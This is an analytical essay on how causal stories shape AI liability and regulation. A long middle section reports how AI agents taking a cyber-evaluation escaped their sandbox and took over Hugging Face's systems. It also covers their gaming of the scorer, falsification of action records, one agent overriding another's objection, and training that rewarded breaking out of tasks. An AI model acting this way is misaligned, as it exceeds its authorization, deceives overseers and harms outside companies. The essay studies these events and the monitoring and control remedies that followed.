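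The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that courts would read the bill as forbidding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this (California Legislature, 2025). The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case in the usual way.

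The legislature has barred defendants from using one of Stone's causal stories as an excuse, the intentional story in which the AI system itself meant to cause the harm. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is Stone's accidental story, or that the user was to blame, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. The law leaves open whether an AI system can have intentions, but bars this defence either way.

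The permission to blame other people matters more given the mock-jury results. Jurors who cannot assign fault to the machine may assign some of it to the user or the victim, and AB 316 leaves defendants free to encourage them. California at least reduces an award only by the victim's own share of fault, however large that is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest also letting a victim collect everything she is owed from any one company or user that had been careless with generative AI. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money, but it would not restore what the victim loses when they shift blame to her.

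## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 told in four ways

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Over the next six weeks, people blamed hackers, the agents, the way OpenAI had trained them, bad luck and careless management. These explanations cover all four cells of Stone's grid, and OpenAI offered most of them.

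### What the agents did

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI system can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains that the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the test in an environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another, but from 8 July they got around those controls. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already public, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

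Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

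Hugging Face's records of the break-in match OpenAI's, so there is little doubt about what happened, but the agents' motives are less certain. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

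### Unknown hackers

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and did not name anyone behind it. Some journalists assumed that people were behind it. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* discussed what kind of model "the attackers" might have used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was more careful about assuming human involvement and presented the case as a shift "from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations". If there were human attackers, the break-in was a misuse of AI and so had an intentional cause.

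The assumption was reasonable, since eight months earlier Anthropic had reported that hackers had used Claude against about thirty organizations. OpenAI does not seem to have suspected its own agents either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

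The misuse story lasted five days, but its remedy, giving defenders AI of their own to counter criminals' AI agents, lasted longer. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected security teams wider access to its models. In its August report, OpenAI told organizations in every industry to expect such attacks and to use more AI for defence. In OpenAI's announcement, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved "a point we've long believed", that safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

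OpenAI sells AI models and Hugging Face distributes open ones, so both had this solution ready before the problem arose. They may still be right, just as there were good reasons to keep the explosive detectors after the sabotage theory of Flight 800 failed.

### Agents trying to pass a test

After OpenAI came forward, the agents replaced the hackers in the story. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had gone into Hugging Face's database for the answers. In its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face similarly described the intrusion, from the agent's point of view, as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

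All three statements treat the AI system as an agent with its own aim. In their account, the system intended to pass, and the harm to Hugging Face was a means or a side effect. They place misalignment among intentional causes, in a mild form.

Fortune made the story milder still by telling readers that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The transcripts contradict this. In the reasoning these models write out before they act, one agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that many agents acknowledged their conduct was unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. A few refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack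 began, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

The investigators also disagreed with the first accounts about what the agents were looking for. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, which Greenblatt (2026) calls a universal cheat in a summary of the full report. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to fool it. They searched Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

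Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined the attack at its busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So "mainly the scorer" is a fair summary of the evidence, but the percentages are rough.

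The agents had misjudged the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they got their answers, so they could have submitted those answers on the first evening and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Whether the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers for answers or for information about the scorer makes no difference to the company, but it does affect the causal story. Someone who looks up an answer may not realize that the rules forbid it, but someone who studies how the examiner detects cheating knows that he is cheating. The motive also affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. OpenAI's technical report still emphasizes the search for answers, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the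 solutions online".

Some agents did more than study the scorer. At least a fifth of those in the sample showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and gave no sign of trying to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but their methods would also have deceived a person relying on the same record.

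One can also tell a mechanical story about how the agents dealt with each other. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Like an official who follows orders, it set aside its own objection and acted on another's purpose. But the agent that gave the order had no authority over it, and neither agent was carrying out a human's purpose.

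### What the training rewarded

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to its own training. It had trained the internal model to persist and to work with other agents, among other things. Its researchers reviewed the training records and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by breaking out of its task. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was again rewarded.

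OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents. Training had encouraged persistence, teamwork and a habit of going outside the task, and all three contributed to the July attack.

This resembles Stone's mechanical cause, since OpenAI wanted a persistent, cooperative model and got one. But nobody at the company wanted it to attack Hugging Face, so on a strict reading the harm was inadvertent. OpenAI also said that reward hacking is a long-standing problem found in every current frontier model. That appears to be true, and it also spreads responsibility across the industry.

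The test itself was another part of OpenAI's explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely as any other to come up there. Some of the unsolved tasks may merely be very hard, but the creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent that rarely gives up, facing a task it can't do, has a strong reason to look for another route. OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to join the board the longer it let them work, so the difficulty of the tasks and the length of the runs probably both mattered.

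Blaming the test means partly blaming the people who chose it. A school that sets an unsolvable exam is partly responsible for the cheating, especially if the people who wrote the exam have warned that many questions have no answer.

OpenAI influenced which of these stories outsiders could check. It agreed on seven questions with Wijk and colleagues, including one it had requested about whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. These limits don't mean that OpenAI was hiding something, since it published damaging findings about its own training and twice invited the investigators back to see more data. But the evidence about training comes almost entirely from OpenAI, while the evidence about the test comes from two sources.

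### Bad luck or missed warnings

Two more of OpenAI's explanations pull in opposite directions. Its technical report calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages that drew agents away from their own work. The report also stresses that the agents had used flaws in other companies' software that nobody had known about. This is close to Stone's accidental cause. (Willison's phrase "accidental attack" is looser, since it also fits an attack that OpenAI carelessly allowed.)

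The unknown flaws are the best evidence for bad luck, since OpenAI could not have repaired flaws it did not know about. It is harder to accept that the combination of causes was a surprise, because OpenAI had trained the models to persist and ExploitGym had included an estimate of how many tasks were impossible. The messages were not new either. Agents had started leaving notes for one another in May, and late that month a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules.

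More warnings followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the service down, and the next day investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but by the following evening the agents had a new message board.

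Much of the coverage of the August reports therefore told a story of inadvertent cause about OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reached the conclusion in its title, and advisers to IANS complained that broader questions about standards and governance were still unanswered.

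OpenAI accepted much of this. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also disclosed that it already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. As in the Raine family's account of ChatGPT, the company had a suitable precaution but was using it somewhere else.

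A harsher critic could call the decision to resume testing a calculated risk. OpenAI knew by 5 July that an intruder had taken control of one of its systems, and its staff had linked the earlier alarm to this test. But the company says that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. If so, the knowledge was spread among people who had not combined it, which is a common form of organizational carelessness. Neither report shows that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on another company. OpenAI's restart of the tests after incomplete repairs is documented, but the claim that it knowingly risked other people's systems is an inference that the outside investigators had no mandate to test.

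Stone's ranking of defences helps to explain why OpenAI accepted a story about its own carelessness. Once its agents had been identified as the attackers, it could hardly have blamed anyone else. The story also suits the company, because if the fault lies in monitoring and communication between teams, OpenAI can repair it and carry on.

### The remedies

The table sets out the remedy that goes most naturally with each story, and what had come of it by the autumn of 2026.

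| Story | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers misused AI | AI tools for defenders | OpenAI gave Hugging Face wider access to its models |
| The agents broke in to pass a test | Withdraw the model and train others to stay within their task | OpenAI locked away the internal model and says it is expanding such training |
| Training rewarded cheating | An independent inquiry into the training | OpenAI examined its own training runs |
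| A rare coincidence defeated the controls | Several independent layers of isolation | OpenAI cut back internet access and began rebuilding its test environments |
| OpenAI missed the warnings | Monitoring, clearer rules for stopping a test and an official investigation | OpenAI expanded its monitoring, and a senator opened an investigation |

Several of the remedies would have made sense under almost any of the stories, so the match between stories and remedies is less neat than it looks in a table. Stronger isolation would hold back an agent that intends to cheat, one with bad habits from training, or one that has merely gone wrong. It would also have made up for some of the staff's mistakes. OpenAI could therefore adopt it without deciding which explanation was right. The same is true of monitoring, which the company now requires for all training and testing in which models at least as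 capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Retraining depends more on the diagnosis. OpenAI says it is teaching models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no right to give them. Both measures assume that the agents acted from habits that training can change. If the agents were only obeying the wrong instructions, teaching them to distrust such instructions might be enough. If they had learned to get around restrictions because training rewarded it, OpenAI also has to stop rewarding it. The company says it now scores how a model completes a task as well as whether it does.

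OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for a time on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August it wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause may not have been a response to the incident alone, because OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards to prepare for the abilities of its next model, Astra. One would expect people to propose a pause if they think that the agents' aims are the problem and that nobody yet knows how to correct them. But OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and then began to resume some of its research under the new controls, which fits its own story that its controls had fallen behind.

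METR's remedy for the training story was harder for a company to accept. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that independent investigators find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was much narrower. They took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions, but wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. This disclosure is a good reason to trust them, and it also shows why an investigator who depends on an invitation is in a weak position.

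Public authorities can investigate without being asked. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. This remedy suits the story about missed warnings because investigators can ask who knew what, and when. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. That inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so it is a poor example of a causal story producing a remedy, though investigators could later use information about the incident.

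Anthropic had a similar problem at almost the same time and explained it differently. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. This is an inadvertent story about whoever set up the tests, with less about the models than OpenAI's story. The obvious remedy is to set the tests up correctly, but Anthropic also halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, much as OpenAI had done. Anthropic's explanation leaves open whether a better-aligned model would have stopped when it reached a real organization's systems.

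## Which AI harms have met with binding law

OpenAI chose most of the remedies that followed the Hugging Face break-in, and it could drop most of them without breaking any law. Binding law is harder to obtain and escape than voluntary remedies, so it is a better guide to which causal stories have succeeded in politics. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Stone the view that stories with an intentional cause are the easiest to turn into policy. If so, we would expect legislators to have dealt with misuse of AI first, accidents second and structural risks last.

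Official attention has not followed this order. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's ratings of how fully 684 American federal documents on AI treated each of 24 risks. Weak security, unreliable systems and failures of governance received the most attention, even though an unreliable system can cause harm without a villain. Stone's view of complex causes fits the evidence better. MIT's *Risk Subdomain*, which covers the larger archive those documents came from, lists environmental harm, the concentration of power and the devaluation of human work among the least covered risks. Harms from many AI agents interacting were also near the bottom, though the federal documents date from before the Hugging Face incident.

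But the 684 documents include bills that never passed. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described any governance measures in detail, so officials can discuss a risk at length without requiring anyone to address it.

### Seven harms in North Carolina

Gaikwad and colleagues studied what AI policies let affected people do. Their title borrows two Sanskrit words that the economist Amartya Sen used for formal rules and for what those rules deliver to people. They collected 49 documents from 19 states, with 31 on North Carolina and one from each of the other states. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. A language model proposed codes for the documents, but the researchers read the provisions themselves to decide which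 were binding.

The table condenses what they found about seven harms in the North Carolina record.

| Harm | Who answers for it | Response | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual imagery of minors; altered private images | Individual offender | Felony charges; victims can sue and have images destroyed | In effect |
| Deepfakes of individuals | Creator or distributor | A new offence and a right to sue | Proposed |
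| Errors by professionals who use AI | The professional | The professional alone is liable; the developer is shielded | Proposed |
| AI safety incidents | Developer | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Proposed |
| AI in benefits decisions | State agency | A person makes the final decision; no new route for complaints | Advisory |
| Public concerns about agencies' use of AI | State agency | Staff read public feedback | Advisory |
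| Unequal access and lost jobs | Managers of state programmes | Training and similar programmes | Advisory |

The only remedy in effect addresses the harm with the clearest culprit and victim. A 2024 statute made it a felony to create, distribute or possess AI-generated sexual images of an identifiable minor. It also extended an older law on private images to let people sue when they appear in realistic AI-generated ones.

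A family that loses its benefits through an AI error gets much less legal protection. The roadmap recommends that agencies disclose their use of AI and leave the final decision to a person. One council member told the researchers, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Existing state policy already directs agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but under its terms nobody can enforce this in court. The family still has the ordinary right to appeal, though people who don't know that an AI system was involved have little reason to mention it.

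Unequal access to AI has no culprit and no single victim who could sue. The state responds by offering programmes, such as training in using AI and access to computing power.

Gaikwad and colleagues present this only as a descriptive pattern, though it seems to support Stone well. They note that the agency in a benefits case is easy to identify, and that the bill on safety incidents would regulate developers without accusing them of intending harm. So neither intent nor an identifiable agent is enough to separate the harms that got enforcement provisions from those that did not. Their table also gives reason for caution, because the deepfake bill deals with deliberate offenders and obvious victims but has not advanced since 2025.

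One enacted remedy is also very little evidence. Two of the seven harms have an intentional offender, so a legislature that picked one harm at random would choose one of those two about 29 percent of the time.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of institution. Only the legislature can create a crime or a new right to sue, while the governor needs no one's approval to order agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems. The roadmap came from the executive, which could not itself have given benefits claimants a right to sue. The executive could have used the roadmap to ask the legislature for that right, but it did not.

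### The same contrast in Washington and Brussels

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) describes it as the first federal statute to cover both authentic and AI-generated images. The act's supporters included a Texas student who was fourteen when a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of her. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

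*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that Congress had failed to enact two earlier bills on the same subject, the SHIELD Act and the DEFIANCE Act. The intentional story had much the same villains and victims each time, so something else must explain why the third attempt succeeded. The new bill had the support of the president's wife, Melania Trump, and of several large technology companies.

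The Take It Down Act also binds companies that intended no harm. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. Failing to do so is an omission, which Stone would class as an inadvertent cause. Legislators used a story about malicious individuals to justify a duty on companies such as Meta and Google. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law against "nudification" technology. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the law mainly targets the applications people use to make nudified images. A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs has a much weaker claim to have meant no harm than one that sells a general image generator.

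The European Union offers a closer comparison, because a single amending regulation treated two harms differently. The EU's AI Act of 2024 placed duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. The main worry with these systems is unintended error and bias. In 2026 the amending regulation postponed those duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems built into products. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, from December 2026.

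This fits Stone's claim well, but there are other reasons for the difference. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties with the help of technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished. A ban depends much less on such standards. The ban also followed what Kingdon would call a focusing event, a scandal in the winter of 2025–26 in which users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images of women and some of children. And the EU enacted the high-risk duties two years before the ban, so the order in which the rules were enacted, unlike the order in which they take effect, counts against Stone's claim.

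The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive is weaker evidence for Stone's account than it first appears. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, a court could in some cases presume that the breach had caused what the system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stone might have expected the bill to fail because the harms it covered were inadvertent.

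But in 2024 the EU had already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies strict liability to software. Opponents of the AI directive argued that the new product rules made it unnecessary, which was only partly true, since those rules don't cover discrimination, for example. Still, someone injured by a defective AI product will be able to claim compensation without proving fault, let alone intent.

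### Laws without a culprit

The clearest counterexamples are laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

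SB 53 covers several causal stories. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, which is misuse, and a model that evades its developer's control, which is closer to misalignment. Neither part implies that the developer intends the harm. When Congress considered overriding state AI laws, the California Attorney General's Office defended the state's new requirements as a guard against "AI-induced catastrophic harms", which had not yet happened and so had no victims.

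New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI system itself, does not depend on anyone's intention either.

Like *Griggs*, several discrimination laws don't require intent, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Illinois prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment, and New York City requires employers to have hiring tools audited for bias before using them.

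The next table compares the main laws by the type of harm they address. The classification is an interpretation, since legislators do not label their statutes this way.

| Law | Type of cause | Who has the duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, ban on publication | Intentional | Anyone who publishes an image | In effect since May 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, removal of images | Inadvertent, by omission | Platforms | In effect since May 2026 |
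| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Intentional | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Applies from December 2026 |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Mostly inadvertent | Developers and deployers | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Inadvertent | Developers and deployers | Withdrawn |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Inadvertent | Developers and deployers | Replaced before it took effect |
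| California SB 53 | Mixed | Large frontier developers | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mixed | Large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The laws without a culprit were more likely to have problems after they passed. Colorado delayed its act and then replaced it in May 2026. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the new version gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it. They also note that New York City's audits have produced compliance with the procedure but left other mechanisms to fix biased tools. The laws against intimate imagery, by contrast, threaten offenders with prison. Perhaps an intentional story affects how severe a law is more than whether one exists. This claim is narrower than the one Gaikwad and colleagues attribute to Stone, and eight provisions chosen for their prominence cannot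 establish it.

Federal politicians have made a similar distinction. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for federal legislation that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety alone. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended the framework it published the following March by pointing to the danger of laws such as Colorado's AI Act and the RAISE Act. Neither law depends on an intentional cause, but both also impose costs on large companies, which may be the real objection.

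### Why some harms come first

Ease of drafting is a strong rival explanation. Most states already had laws against sharing private photographs, and legislators could extend them to images made with AI. A law that lets people challenge AI decisions has to define which systems it covers and what counts as an error. One member of North Carolina's council recalled that even defining high-risk data had been hard, and others expected lawsuits over any new statute.

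However, an intentional story helps make a law easy to draft. A criminal statute usually needs an act, a state of mind and a penalty, and a story about someone who deliberately made a fake nude picture supplies the first two. To that extent, ease of drafting may be one way Stone's pattern comes about.

A story of intentional harm may help a bill pass a legislature without helping the law survive in court. In 2019 Texas became the first state to legislate against deepfakes in elections, and other states followed. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) cites a Bloomberg Law forecast from November 2024 that elections and obscenity would keep driving AI laws. Both subjects involve people who deceive or abuse others on purpose, as Stone would have expected. But in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted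 with a federal law that protects platforms and the other on free speech grounds. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* argues that the First Amendment protects even AI-generated sexual imagery and political misinformation, despite the harm they do.

Existing law also affects which new laws legislators need. Older statutes often covered only real photographs, so victims of fake ones had little protection. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system, however, can already use general discrimination law. Counting only AI laws can therefore make a well-regulated harm look neglected. Hung and colleagues found less AI-specific attention to finance and health care than experts' ratings of vulnerability would suggest, but warn that ordinary regulation may already protect people in those industries.

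Lobbying explains much of the same pattern. AI developers and the companies that buy their products have trade associations, while people who make sexual images of their classmates do not. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that Gaikwad and colleagues cite, found that the number of AI lobbying relationships in Washington rose 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and that 85 percent of the lobbyists in 2023 represented corporate interests. Companies also have unusual opportunities to tell their own causal stories. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Kentucky's AI task force heard from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce.

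This pattern fits Stone's view that politically strong groups often escape blame. But it is hard to tell whether the type of causal story or political strength explains it, because the offenders in the intentional stories about AI are usually politically weak and the companies in the inadvertent stories are usually strong. Both explanations therefore predict laws against the offenders.

The frontier laws help a little because they bind strong companies that are not accused of meaning any harm. California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes, to be able to shut their models down and to pay for independent audits. Many technology companies opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which addressed many of the same dangers but concentrated on disclosure, and which Anthropic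 had endorsed. The causal story had barely changed, but the remedy had become much cheaper. (An expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto also favoured transparency, so cost was not the only difference.)

Cost might also explain North Carolina's caution about its own AI systems. A law against fake sexual images adds some work for prosecutors and courts, but a right to challenge AI decisions about benefits would require staff to hear complaints, and the state would have to pay for its mistakes. Council members repeatedly mentioned limited capacity, and one said that some commitments were scheduled around what overworked staff could manage. Others suspected industry influence, although one member described companies as "begging for guardrails".

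Bills may also pass because their sponsors avoid a partisan fight. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with four case studies of laws from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early AI bills won support from both parties when advocates proposed flexible measures, relied on academics whom both sides trusted and avoided subjects that already divided the parties. They call the last tactic "subsystem shopping". For example, a sponsor might present a bill on biased algorithms as an insurance pricing measure to avoid a debate about race.

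In this account, the definition of the problem, the choice of remedy, the remedy's supporters and the policy field all matter. But the case studies cover only bills that passed, so they cannot show whether failed bills lacked these advantages. Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it.

### An experiment with state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers on how legislators respond to stories about AI. In late 2021, an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, sending each one of six messages at random. The message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and it emphasized either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone at the office clicked a link,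 or registered for or attended a webinar.

Expert information drew 28 percent more engagement from offices than the background message did, and stories drew 34 percent more. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were as effective as expert information, not more effective. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition. Offices were more responsive in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

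The experiment did not vary the type of cause. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested Williams for theft in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image of a shoplifter. His arrest has an inadvertent cause, since the police meant to catch a thief and relied on a bad match. The story about China describes a rivalry and no particular harm that somebody caused. Legislators clicked on both, which suggests that a story can get their attention without a villain.

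Getting attention is only an early step towards a binding law. Williams took a different route and sued, and in a 2024 settlement the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone.

To test Stone's claim directly, researchers would send every legislator's office the same story, perhaps about a family that wrongly loses its benefits, and change only the cause. In one version a hacker altered the family's file, in another the agency skipped a routine check, and in a third the software company knew about the error and said nothing. The researchers would also need to ask each legislator about a specific bill, since clicking on a link takes little effort and doesn't commit a legislator to anything.
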